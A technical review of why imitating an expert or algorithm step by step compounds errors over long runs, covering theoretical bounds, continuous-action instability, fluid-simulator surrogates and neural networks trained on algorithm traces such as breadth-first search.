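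Foster, Block and Misra also ran experiments with runs of different lengths. They used a walking robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, an Atari game, and a language task in which a transformer writes strings of balanced brackets. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the imitators in the walking and Atari tasks did not fall further behind their experts as the runs got longer. The theory allows length to have more effect in the bracket task, because longer strings can have deeper nesting. Representing the expert may then take a larger class of models, which would increase log(|Π|).

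The bound compares imitator and expert only on runs of the same kind and length as the demonstrations, so it gives no guarantee for a network that learned from 25-step traces and then runs for 250 steps.

### When the network cannot represent the expert

If no model in the class matches the expert, the guarantee breaks down. Rohatgi and colleagues study how badly, using an approximation factor C. It relates the learned model's squared Hellinger distance from the expert to the smallest distance that any model in the class achieves:

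D²(learned) ≤ C · D²(best) + an error that vanishes with more data.

If the factor C were 1, training would eventually find a model as good as the best one available. Rohatgi and colleagues show that C can grow in proportion to T under standard next-token training, even with unlimited data.

This growth can occur without covariate shift. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which no token depends on earlier ones, so an early error cannot influence a later step. A model with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1 writes T binary tokens. In a common context, which has probability 1 − 1/T, the correct tokens are fair coin flips, and the model outputs 1 with probability σ(θ/√T), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In a rare context, which has probability 1/T, every correct token is 1, and the model outputs 1 with probability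 σ(θ).

With θ = 0, the model is perfect in the common context but almost always fails in the rare one, where it produces 100 ones in a row with probability 2^(−100). Setting θ = 1 raises that probability to only about 2 in 100 trillion, but it lowers the average log loss. For T = 100, the loss in the rare context falls from 69 to 31, which lowers the average by 0.38. The coins in the common context become slightly biased, which raises the average by only 0.12. Minimizing log loss therefore gives θ = 1, which makes 99% of the output worse while the other 1% is still almost always wrong. The resulting model's squared Hellinger error is about four times the best achievable at T = 100, and about 300 times at T = 10,000.

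A network that imitates an algorithm could face the same trade-off. If it cannot handle one kind of graph, the loss on those graphs adds up over every step, and training may give up some accuracy on all other graphs to reduce that loss slightly. No experiment discussed here isolates this effect.

Rohatgi and colleagues then make log loss more robust by selecting among several trained models and by mixing the expert's own probabilities into the loss, but the factor still grows about linearly with T. They prove that this applies to every method that fits the model one step at a time, including any loss that is a sum over steps when the steps share no parameters. They acknowledge a weakness in this proof. The best model's error in their construction is only 2^(−T), so even T times that error is negligible for long runs. Their result for ordinary log loss does not have this weakness.

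The data contain enough information to avoid the growth. The ρ-estimator compares candidate models in pairs by the probabilities they give to whole runs, then selects the candidate that does best in its least favourable comparison. Its score is bounded, so one very improbable run cannot dominate the result as it can with log loss. The method keeps C constant at any horizon, but the search over pairs is impractical for large model classes.

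To find out what a practical algorithm could achieve, Rohatgi and colleagues studied a simple class of models in which fixed features of the text determine the next token through learned linear weights. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, any efficient algorithm has a C that grows faster than a certain function of T, which itself grows more slowly than any power of T. For two-token vocabularies, they found an efficient algorithm that reduces C from about T to T/K for any constant K, but it needs more computation as K increases.

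Jiang and colleagues largely closed this wide gap in November 2026 for two-token models of this kind. Their efficient algorithm achieves a factor on the order of √T by giving less weight to the few runs that would otherwise pull the parameters in extreme directions. For 10,000 steps, the factor would drop from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100. They also prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can do better in general if it must return a single model from the class. It is unknown whether anything similar is possible for deep networks, which also learn their features.

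Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the growing factor comes from measuring error with the Hellinger distance. They instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between whole sequences, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the model's. Log loss minimises exactly this quantity. By this measure, the approximation factor stays close to 1 at any length, and only the error from limited data grows linearly with T.

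The results are compatible because they use different benchmarks. In the coin example, the best KL divergence is at least 0.31 at every length, whereas the best squared Hellinger error is about 2/T, so a factor of 1 on the KL divergence is no better than a factor of T on the Hellinger error. The Hellinger distance seems the better measure for a procedure whose runs are either right or wrong. If the model has almost no chance of reproducing a run, the Hellinger distance counts that run once, while KL divergence keeps growing as the model makes the run less probable.

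### Which condition fails for a copied algorithm

A fixed network can fail to copy an algorithm reliably because it has too little depth, because the state is missing information, or because it was trained on too few demonstrations, and only the last of these is a data problem.

Depth matters because a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of operations in sequence at each step. Dijkstra's algorithm has to find the smallest distance among all unvisited nodes. A network that did this by comparing values in pairs would need about five rounds of comparisons for 30 nodes and ten for 1,000, so it could represent the algorithm exactly on small graphs but not on large ones. Breaking the step into smaller ones would help, but it would make the run longer. According to Foster, Block and Misra's bound, a longer run need not require more demonstrations if the network can represent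 every small step and only the final answer counts.

In the four-node table, the distances are 0, 3, 1 and 4 after both step 3 and step 4, but the correct next action differs. After step 3 the algorithm still has to visit node D, while after step 4 it is finished. Only the list of visited nodes distinguishes the two states. A deterministic network that receives only the distances has to act the same way both times, so it either stops a step early or never stops.

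Training loss helps tell these problems apart. A deterministic algorithm has one correct action per state, so a network that can represent it can bring the loss close to zero. If the loss is near zero in training but not on new problems, more demonstrations should help. If it stays well above zero in training, the likely causes are the network's capacity, its input or the optimiser's failure to find a good solution. This test cannot detect covariate shift, though. In the racing game, a linear model was adequate for the task and did about as well on held-out images as in training, but it failed once its own steering determined which images it received. Bagnell considers the assumption that the model class contains the expert far too strict in general. The assumption is more plausible for a short program than for a human driver, provided the network receives everything the program uses.

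The expert can also be unreliable, particularly if it is another language model. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an expert that takes a random action with probability η at each step, while the learner tries to match the expert without this noise. The number of demonstrations needed then grows roughly as (1 − η)^(−T), where T is the number of steps. With 1% noise and 1,000 steps, only about 0.004% of demonstrations contain no random action, and the number needed grows by a factor of more than 20,000. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert what to do in states that the learner reaches itself, the number grows only polynomially with T. An exact program does not cause this problem, because it takes no random actions.

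The favourable bounds also depend on actions being discrete. An imitator can choose the same node as Dijkstra's algorithm, but it will almost never match a real number exactly. The theoretical paper *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that log loss cannot ensure successful imitation of a deterministic expert with continuous actions. In that setting, a small error on the expert's states can grow as fast as 2^T, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026). The hidden activations that a looped network passes between steps are also continuous, so the horizon-independent bound for discrete actions does not rule out drift in them.

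## Algorithms that damp errors and algorithms that amplify them

A network that outputs real numbers is slightly wrong at almost every step. The outcome of a long run then depends on whether later steps shrink these small errors, keep them or enlarge them. In the simplest model, each step multiplies the existing error e by a factor ρ and adds a new error ε:

e(t+1) = ρ · e(t) + ε.

With e(0) = 0, the error after T steps is ε(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(T−1)).

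| ρ | Error after 100 steps (ε = 0.01) | Steps until the error reaches 1 (ε = 0.01) | Steps until the error reaches 1 (ε = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | never | never |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,378 | 26 | 49 |

An update rule with ρ below 1 is a contraction, which means it brings any two states closer together. Old errors fade, and the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − ρ), however long the run. At ρ = 1 the errors add up, so making each step ten times more accurate allows a run ten times as long for the same total error. At ρ = 1.1 the same improvement less than doubles the length of the run.

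### Gradient descent, counters and chaos

Gradient descent minimises a function by repeatedly moving a short way downhill. For the function (θ − 3)²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the update is θ ← θ − 0.1(θ − 3). Each step multiplies both the distance to the minimum at 3 and the distance between any two runs by 0.9, so an imitator that is off by 0.01 at every step ends up within about 0.1 of the minimum. Other convex functions behave similarly if they curve upwards in every direction and the learning rate is small enough. Along a flat direction the factor is 1, so errors do not shrink. With a learning rate of 2.1, the factor for the function above becomes −1.1 and the run diverges.

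A counter has ρ = 1, because a count that is off by one stays off by one. A parity check, which tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, also preserves an error, as does the bit-copying network described earlier.

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially until they are as large as the states themselves. The rule x ← 2x mod 1, which doubles a number and drops its integer part, turns a difference of one in a million into a difference of order one within about 20 steps. Turbulent fluids are also chaotic, but differences grow much more slowly per simulation step. In *Staying on the Attractor*, Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) simulated turbulence from two starting points 0.1% apart. The difference grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 23 steps, so ρ, the growth factor per step, was about 1.04.

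The same algorithm can damp one error and keep another. The Bellman–Ford algorithm also finds shortest paths, but it rechecks every node repeatedly and lowers a distance whenever it finds a shorter route. In the four-node graph from the first section, the correct distance to B is 3. If a network imitating the algorithm mistakenly stores 4, the next round finds the route through C and corrects it. If it stores 2, no route is shorter, so the error is permanent and D's distance also ends up too low.

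### The learned rule has a factor of its own

An imitator of a contracting algorithm can learn a rule that amplifies errors, even when its training error is small. Suppose the correct rule is s ← 0.9s, the imitator has learned s ← 1.1s, and all training states lie between −0.01 and 0.01. On those states, the outputs of the two rules differ by at most 0.002. But starting from 0.01, repeating the correct rule shrinks the state towards zero, while repeating the learned rule increases it to about 138 after 100 steps.

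Let F be the correct rule, F̂ the learned one, and s and ŝ the states that the two runs have reached. There are two ways to split the error after the next step:

- F̂(ŝ) − F(s) = [F(ŝ) − F(s)] + [F̂(ŝ) − F(ŝ)]. Here ρ belongs to the algorithm, but ε is the imitator's error in states that it reached itself, which ordinary training does not measure.
- F̂(ŝ) − F(s) = [F̂(ŝ) − F̂(s)] + [F̂(s) − F(s)]. Here ε is the familiar error on the expert's states, but ρ belongs to the imitator.

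A contracting algorithm therefore protects its imitator from compounding error only if the imitator is accurate near the expert's states as well as on them. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) applies the same split, using the imitator's own ρ, to networks that simulate physical systems. Fine-tuning these networks on rollouts made one-step accuracy worse but improved rollouts up to the length used in training. In effect, it raised ε but lowered ρ. Chaos limits how far ρ can fall, because an accurate copy of a chaotic system has to amplify differences about as fast as the system does.

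### Measuring amplification in language models

In a language model, each step depends on all the earlier steps in the context, so a single ρ is not enough. Li and Duan measure the dependence with Jacobians. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that relates small changes in an input to changes in the output, and its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch such a change. An error at step 1 can reach step 4 directly, through step 2, through step 3, or through both. Li and Duan multiply the norms along each route and add up the products. The resulting factor A(i) limits how much an error at step i can grow by the last step. Their bound is

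loss gap ≤ C · Σ A(i) · ε(i) + a second-order term.

The loss gap is the difference between the model's loss at the last step of a rollout and its loss at the same step under teacher forcing. ε(i) is the largest teacher-forced error at step i, and C is an upper bound on how fast the loss can change with the output. The second-order term accounts for errors too large for the derivatives to describe well.

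This bound can grow large even when every norm is below 1, because the number of routes doubles with each additional step. If every step had a sensitivity of 0.5 to each earlier step, A(i) would be 0.5 · 1.5^(T−i−1), which grows exponentially. Growth is bounded if each step's sensitivities to all earlier steps sum to less than the same fixed limit below 1.

Li and Duan fine-tuned three small language models on graph algorithms, using graphs of ten nodes. For Bellman–Ford, two of the models gave these results:

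| Steps | Qwen-1.5B: loss gap | Qwen-1.5B: bound | Llama-1B: loss gap | Llama-1B: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 3,300 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 54,000 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 550,000 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 6.9 | 1.84 | 4.3 million |

For Qwen, the bound is six to nine times the measured gap. For Llama, it is 2.3 million times the gap at five steps, mostly because of the second-order term. The bound and the gap rise together, and Li and Duan describe both as growing exponentially, which fits the bound better than the gap. Llama's gap grows by factors of 6, 2.8 and 2.2 from one row to the next, which looks more like a power of the number of steps. Five steps are also too few to predict a run of 100. In addition, the derivatives describe a weighted average over possible tokens, but a model that writes out its steps picks one token, so a small disturbance either leaves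 that choice unchanged or switches it to a different token.

In a much simpler setting, Li and Duan prove that training produces a contraction. A one-layer transformer receives examples of a linear function with unknown weights and learns from demonstrations of gradient descent to write successive estimates of those weights. The trained network's Jacobian from one estimate to the next is close to I − ηS, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and S is the average of xxᵀ over the example inputs x. This matrix generalizes the factor 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 above to many dimensions. The Jacobian's norm is below 1, so the contributions of old errors form a converging series.

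The linear result is a slight adaptation of earlier work, which Li and Duan extend to quadratic functions. The proofs assume a special weight initialization and unlimited training data. The quadratic proof also assumes that the first estimate is at least three quarters of the true weights. The proofs show that next-step training can find a contracting solution, but not that a large language model will find one.

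For real language models, Li and Duan reduce amplification in two ways. They train on a random sample of the steps, which makes the run shorter, and they round the weights to a few bits during training. Both methods make individual steps less accurate. On Dijkstra's algorithm, one-bit weights cut the total amplification factor from 34.4 to 9.3 but raised the summed one-step errors from 1.8 to 2.9. Accuracy still rose from 73.1% to 76.2%. On Bellman–Ford, one-bit weights barely reduced amplification and lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 69.6%, while four-bit weights raised accuracy to 80.3%.

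Across seven tasks, the combined method beat the best alternative by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and by 3.5 points on inputs 10% longer than in training. (Li and Duan report gains of 3.5% and 8.2%, which appear to be relative.) On inputs 20% longer, every method's accuracy fell below 25%. Lower amplification evidently helps, but it does not solve length generalization.

### Exponential error in a stable system

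Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that when actions are continuous, such as a robot's forces or joint angles, an imitator's error can grow exponentially even if the physical system damps errors. In the systems they study, disturbances fade exponentially both when nothing reacts to the state (open-loop stability) and when the expert reacts at every step (closed-loop stability). Yet for any training method that returns smooth, deterministic imitators, there is a system in this family where the error over a rollout of T steps grows like 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a cap, which is a factor of about 130 for 100 steps.

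The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In the version below, the state is two numbers, p and q, and the action is two numbers, u and v.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.4p + 0.6q + u | −0.9p + 0.6q + u |
| Next q | −0.6p + 0.2q + v | 0.2q + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4p − 0.6q | 0.9p − 0.6q |
| Expert's v | 0.6p | 0 |

Both systems are stable without any action. System 1 is stable even though p grows by a factor of 1.4, because a positive p also pushes q down, and a negative q then pulls p back.

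In all demonstrations of this part of the task, p is 0. Both experts then choose u = −0.6q and v = 0, and q shrinks by the same factor in both systems, so no one can tell from the recordings which system produced them. An imitator learns to use u = −0.6q, but the demonstrations don't determine how it reacts to p. Suppose it uses u = a·p − 0.6q. The term −0.6q cancels the influence of q on p, which also removes the feedback that kept p under control in system 1. The next p is now (1.4 + a)p in system 1 and (a − 0.9)p in system 2. System 1 is stable only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and system 2 only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilizes both. Even the best compromise, a = −0.25, makes p grow in magnitude by 15% per step in either system.

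The value of p can grow only once it is nonzero. In the full construction, some runs begin with an action that no learner can copy exactly from a finite number of examples, and the remaining error becomes the first nonzero p. The argument also requires that the learner not know the system, because a learner that knew it could choose a reaction that keeps p stable. That option is still available when the experimenter wrote the update rule.

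Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a system of this kind. As training went on, the error on held-out expert data fell, but the policies did worse in rollouts. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system damped the random disturbances.

The result does not apply to discrete actions, because an imitator can match them exactly. If it chooses the wrong node in 1% of runs, the other 99% contain no deviation to amplify, however large ρ is. Only the runs with a mistake are affected, which is why the worst-case bound for discrete actions grows only with the square of the horizon. Continuous actions lack this property, and rounding them to a grid does not necessarily help, since the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

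The theorem for stable systems covers only imitators that react smoothly to the current state, with any randomness independent of that state. Other imitators can avoid compounding error in some cases. Suppose an action u changes p to either 1.1p + u or −1.1p + u, and the imitator does not know which. If u is always the same multiple of p, then p grows in at least one of the two cases, but alternating between u = 1.1p and u = −1.1p brings p to zero within two steps in both.

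Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems that are unstable without control. If the state has enough dimensions, no method that learns only from expert recordings can avoid exponential growth of error in the worst case. They note that these unstable systems are common in aeronautics but less so in robotic manipulation, in a talk on this work titled *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*.

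### Action chunking and noise injection

Roboticists already use two techniques that can prevent this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions under which each one works.

In action chunking, the imitator outputs a sequence of actions from one observation and executes them all before observing again. The exponential growth comes from the imitator reacting badly to its own deviations at every step. Within a chunk it does not react to new deviations, so a stable system has time to damp them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the rollout error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon, provided the chunks exceed a length that grows with the logarithm of the system's constants.

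This guarantee requires open-loop stability. It also assumes that the planned actions would be stable in the system the imitator implicitly predicts, even if that prediction is wrong. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action gives no protection.

The experiments follow this pattern. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing somewhat longer chunks considerably raised the success rate. A low-level controller moves the arm to each commanded position, which makes the system open-loop stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, lacks this stability, and chunking ruined its performance.

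Noise injection changes the demonstrations instead. The experimenter disturbs the expert's actions while recording, so the system drifts off course and the recordings include the expert's recoveries. Pomerleau's shifted road images served the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the rollout error grows in proportion to the horizon, rather than exponentially, if the system and the policies are smooth and the system is stable under the expert's control, even if it is unstable on its own.

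The noise does not have to cover every possible state, because it enters the system the same way an imitator's errors do, through the actions. It therefore pushes the system furthest in the directions where errors would grow most.

The label for each disturbed state must be the action the expert intended, without the noise. On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic. The training data should also include undisturbed runs, because disturbed runs drift away from the path the imitator is supposed to follow. With both precautions, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah, without repeated queries to the expert.

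When a network imitates an algorithm, the equivalent of noise injection is to corrupt a state, run the exact algorithm from there, and train on the result. Chunking helps less with an algorithm like Dijkstra's, because the surrounding program never undoes a visit to the wrong node.

### Networks that copy fluid simulators

A numerical solver simulates a physical system by advancing its state one small time step at a time. Researchers train neural networks to imitate these steps because the networks require much less computation.

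Results vary widely with the system. *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics* (2026) tests a network on a non-chaotic model of electrical activity in nerve cells. After 50 steps, which cover a short period, the error was about 0.5% for one variable and 0.7% for the other. The network's predictions stayed on the correct cycle but their timing drifted slowly, as one would expect if the system damps errors that push it off the cycle but preserves timing errors.

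Turbulence is harder. In *Long-horizon prediction of three-dimensional wall-bounded turbulence with CTA-Swin-UNet and resolvent analysis* (2026), the best network stayed stable for about 150 steps, another for 50, and two others for only 20. *TURTLES* (Platenburg, Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues, 2026) provides 400-step simulations of turbulent flow behind obstacles and reports instability over time and loss of small-scale energy among the main failures of current networks.

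Dai and colleagues traced such failures to the learned rule. They trained a network to copy single steps of a turbulence solver on a 128 × 128 × 128 grid. In rollouts, it failed after a median of 21 steps, either because the energy left a wide plausible range or because the flow froze. Chaos is too slow to explain the explosions, since the energy of a failing run grew more than sevenfold in roughly the time that chaos takes to multiply a small difference by 2.7.

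They then disturbed the same states slightly and compared how the solver and the network responded. In the worst direction they could find, the solver multiplied the disturbance by 1.036 in one step, and the network multiplied it by 2.86. The solver reduced random small-scale disturbances to 0.417 of their size, while the network multiplied them by 1.04. The network had therefore failed to learn the solver's damping and had added an instability of its own. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) also finds, for a simpler chaotic equation, that a network's errors grew faster than the equation's instability would explain.

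The remedy of Dai and colleagues, off-attractor supervision, resembles noise injection. They collected states from the network's rollouts, searched for disturbances that would make it fail, and added disturbances that the solver strongly amplifies or damps. The solver then computed the correct continuation of each disturbed state. Only 242 of these examples, mixed into further training, produced the last row of this table:

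| Training method | Median steps to failure | Normalised error at step 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps only | 21 | 3.50 |
| Noise added to inputs | 29 | 1.28 |
| Denoising after each step | 88 | 1.03 |
| Four-step rollouts | 89 | 0.83 |
| Off-attractor supervision | 721 | 0.74 |

The usual form of noise injection for simulators helped little, probably because of its labels. It adds noise to the input but keeps the state that follows the clean input as the target. This target is nearly correct for small-scale noise, which the solver removes. But a network's own errors are mostly large-scale, and the solver barely changes those in one step, so the target is wrong by about the size of the error. Additional data do not explain the gain either, since a similar amount of new ordinary solver data extended the runs to only 47 steps.

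The best network had the highest one-step error among the compared networks of the same design, with a loss 1.7 times that of the original, but its worst-direction amplification factor had fallen to 1.01. Across seven networks, those with lower amplification tended to fail later (rank correlation −0.93), though seven are too few to establish a general rule. The method worked much less well on a different architecture, which still froze, though after 35 steps instead of 17.

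A rollout that survives for 721 steps can still be an inaccurate forecast. Even the best network's normalised error passed 1 within about 20 steps. Simple accumulation could produce an error that large. With a one-step error of 5% and ρ = 1.04, errors that all point in the same direction add up to about 1.5 in 20 steps. Beyond that range, a simulator can at best reproduce the statistics of the flow, and these were also inaccurate. Over the first 200 steps, the best network's enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls, was 7.4 times the correct value.

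## Networks trained on the execution traces of classical algorithms

In neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers train networks to carry out textbook algorithms on small inputs, then run them for more steps on larger ones. The reference algorithm supplies the correct state at every step, so researchers can see exactly when a long run goes wrong. Some failures have little to do with one-step error, because a network can reproduce every step of every training run and still have learned a rule that fails at later steps.

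### Encoder, processor and decoder

A typical network has three parts. An encoder turns the input and the algorithm's current state into a vector of numbers for each node of a graph. A processor updates each vector using messages from other nodes, with the same weights at every step. A decoder then converts the updated vectors into the algorithm's next state. Lists and strings also become graphs, with one node per element.

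The network is trained to predict the algorithm's intermediate states, which are called hints. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) use depth-first search as an example in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*. This algorithm follows one path through a graph as far as possible before backing up. Its hints include each node's colour (white for undiscovered, grey for discovered, black for finished) and the times at which the search discovered and finished the node.

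Training minimises the errors in the predicted hints and in the final answer together. At test time, the network gets only the input and then runs on its own predicted hints and, usually, its hidden activations. The number of steps often comes from the reference algorithm, so the network does not have to decide when to stop.

### Larger inputs are not always longer runs

In CLRS-30, the benchmark by Veličković and colleagues, networks train on inputs of up to 16 items and are tested on inputs of 64. Triplet-GMPNN, a network from 2022, was long the standard baseline. Huang and colleagues improved it by also training the encoder to preserve enough information to reconstruct the current state.

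The larger gains came from storing a vector for each pair of nodes instead of for each node. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) updates the vector for the pair (i, k) by combining the vectors for (i, j) and (j, k) for every possible intermediate node j. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) uses the same arrangement and trains one network on all thirty tasks without hints. The computation in both designs grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

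| Network | Hints in training | CLRS-30 average |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet-GMPNN | yes | 80–84%, depending on the comparison |
| Triplet-GMPNN with reconstruction | yes | 88.4% |
| FloydNet, without hints | no | 94.8% |
| FloydNet, published result | for 10 of 30 tasks | 96.6% |
| Mohsenvand's shared network | no | 97.2% |

Hints are evidently not necessary for a high score. Yu and colleagues found that removing them improved performance on most tasks, and that networks trained without them also did better on inputs of up to 256 items. But a network trained only on final answers may learn a different procedure, so its score does not show that it follows the reference algorithm.

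The scores are also weak evidence about long runs, because a graph with four times as many nodes may be barely deeper. On the official test for the Bellman–Ford algorithm, the answers lie only 4 to 7 hops from the source. Mohsenvand tested three trained networks, of a design that averages 97.0% on CLRS-30, on a map of 250 towns where the farthest town was 63 roads from the source. The networks had to name the previous town on the shortest route to each town. After 71 steps, they were right for 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 towns. Every town they got wrong was at least 27 roads from the source, whereas routes in training could have at most 15 roads.

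SALSA-CLRS, a 2023 benchmark of six graph algorithms, also trains on graphs of up to 16 nodes but tests on graphs of up to 1,600. Even this hundredfold increase mostly tests graph size rather than search depth. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) found that the average depth of breadth-first search on the benchmark's random graphs rises only from 2.6 hops at 16 nodes to 4.1 at 800. Its Delaunay graphs, which are networks of triangles, are deeper, at about 17 hops for 800 nodes.

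The benchmark's three baseline networks, trained without hints, do much worse on deeper graphs. For breadth-first search on random graphs of 800 nodes, they get 98% to 99% of nodes right, but they get every node right in at most 5% of graphs. On Delaunay graphs of the same size, which are deeper, they get 53% to 67% of nodes right and never get every node in a graph right.

### Several rules fit the same short traces

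In breadth-first search, the hint is the set of nodes reached so far. At each step, a node joins the set if one of its neighbours is already in it, so the set grows by one hop. A second rule could do the same but also mark every node as reached at step 17. If no training graph is more than eight hops deep, the two rules produce identical traces, and adding more such graphs would not help distinguish them.

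A network can learn something like the second rule without an explicit step counter. Suppose each unreached node has a hidden score that starts at −5, and the network marks the node as reached once the score is positive. A reached neighbour adds 10 to the score, as it should. But the score also rises by 0.3 per step if the node has 15 neighbours. After eight steps it is −2.6, so every output is still correct. At step 17 it is 0.1, and the network marks every node with 15 neighbours as reached, however far the search has got.

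This failure is systematic because the drift is part of the rule the network learned. The outputs contain no small errors that could add up. The network's step accuracy in training is 100%, so p^T wrongly predicts success at any length. The bound by Foster, Block and Misra does not apply to runs longer than the demonstrations.

Small training inputs can also leave out cases. Mohsenvand found this when training networks to identify strong components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another along directed edges. In small training graphs, edges from outside a component rarely enter it at several different nodes. On components with five or more such entry points, the networks got every node right only 56% of the time.

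Mohsenvand then changed small graphs one edge at a time, kept those on which several trained networks disagreed, and added them to the training data. This raised the share to 88% and the overall score from 90.0% to 97.1%. But the method can only find gaps that show up in small graphs. Graphs that Mohsenvand designed by hand after diagnosing the problem raised the score to 98.2%, and their advantage grew on larger tests.

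### Premature floods in breadth-first search

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi showed that a network can fit all its hints and still fail in this way. They trained a small network on breadth-first search with 6,000 random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes. Of these graphs, 99% were at most five hops deep and none was deeper than eight. They repeated the training with 23 seeds, each of which sets the initial weights and data order.

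At each step, the network receives the set of nodes it has marked as reached, a flag for the source, and each node's degree (its number of neighbours) divided by eight. It also keeps a hidden vector for each node, which it updates with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a component that mixes the old vector with new information. Breadth-first search needs neither the degree nor the hidden vector, because the set of reached nodes contains everything that matters for the next step.

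Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested the networks on chains of fully connected 16-node clusters. The longest chains had 1,024 nodes and an average depth of 77 hops. On these, 17 of the 23 networks made no errors. The other six were exact for a while and then marked nodes as reached before the search got there, which the researchers call a premature flood. In one example, the network first marked nodes early at step 16 and had marked them all by step 17.

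All six networks reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. In the long chains, they marked between 22% and 92% of nodes as reached too early and none too late. A test of only the final set of reached nodes would miss these errors, since a complete search reaches every node. The errors damage the shortest paths, because the step at which a node is reached determines which neighbour comes before it on the path.

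Depth alone did not cause the floods, because all 23 networks were perfect on mazes with an average depth of 403 hops. Nodes in those mazes have about two neighbours, while nodes in the cluster chains have 15 to 18. In the training data, 99% of nodes had 11 or fewer neighbours and only one had 15. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi set the degree input to the same artificial value at every node, higher values made the flood start sooner. One network flooded after 48 steps at an input of 1.6, after 16 at 1.9 and after 2 at 3.0. At 1.9, all six networks also flooded a maze.

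### Counting steps or drifting

The hidden vector might count steps and trigger the flood at a certain number, or an unusual degree input might push it gradually towards the flood. To test which, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi used a typical degree input of 1.0 for the first k steps and then switched to the true one. This would delay the flood by k steps if the network drifts only under unusual inputs, but not if it counts steps, because it would keep counting before the switch.

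For the network that normally flooded at step 16, with k = 32, counting predicts a flood at step 33, immediately after the switch, and drift predicts one at step 48. The flood came at step 40. By criteria fixed in advance, three of the six networks matched drift, three fell between the two predictions, and none matched counting. In half of the networks, typical inputs also seem to move the hidden vector, but more slowly.

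Another test supplied the true set of reached nodes at every step, so that no earlier mistake could affect the input. With an unusual degree input, the score for marking a node as reached still climbed towards the threshold, even at nodes the search could not yet have influenced. The flood therefore develops in the hidden activations while all the visible outputs are still correct, so teacher forcing on the hints alone would not prevent it.

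The baseline networks of SALSA-CLRS can also flood, although they have no degree input. Among seeds that did well on small graphs, 3 of 7 flooded for one baseline, 1 of 10 for another and 0 of 8 for the third. Each network that flooded started doing so at nearly the same step on mazes and on cluster chains, for example step 18 or step 39. This looks more like counting, but Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not examine these networks' hidden activations. Of the benchmark's own test sets, only the 1,600-node Delaunay set runs past step 18 on every graph, and one network flooded on 199 of the 200 graphs they tested from it.

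### Which remedies work, and where they fail

Several changes removed most or all of the floods from the GRU network. They worked less well on a variant with a residual update, which adds new information to the old hidden vector and rescales the result. The table shows how many of the 23 seeds failed on the long cluster chains.

| Remedy | GRU network | Residual variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 23 |
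| Reset the hidden vector every four steps | 1 | failed in all 3 networks tested |
| Hold the degree input at 1.0 | 0 | 23 |
| Train without the degree input | 0 | 8 |
| Cut gradients between steps | 0 | 23 |
| Add 200 dense graphs to the training data | 0 | 1 |

A reset zeroes the hidden vector but keeps the set of reached nodes. Resets repaired five of the six networks without retraining. The sixth flooded by step five, before the resets could help much. In the residual variant, the floods began at step two or three, and resetting every two steps did not stop them. Resetting is safe here because the hidden vector holds nothing the algorithm needs. If a network stored part of the algorithm's state only in its hidden activations, a reset would erase it.

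Holding the degree input at a typical value made every GRU network perfect on all 21 test sets, including dense graphs only four hops deep, where the unusual input had also lowered accuracy. In the residual variant, this change did not fix the failures on long chains, and it made some results on mazes worse. It also requires knowing which input causes the errors, and some networks have no such input. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed the degree input but had each node sum its neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, 15 of 23 seeds failed. A sum grows with the number of neighbours, so it can also leave the training range.

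The usual training method sends gradients back through all the steps of a run, so the loss at step five also affects what the hidden vector does at step one. Cutting the gradients between steps trains each step only on its own loss, though the vector still passes forward. None of the 23 GRU networks trained this way flooded, compared with six under the usual method. This difference is suggestive at best, since its p-value of 0.03 rises to 0.16 after correction for multiple comparisons. The three networks that the researchers probed further did flood once the degree input reached 2.2 or more. With sums instead of averages, 10 of 23 seeds still failed.

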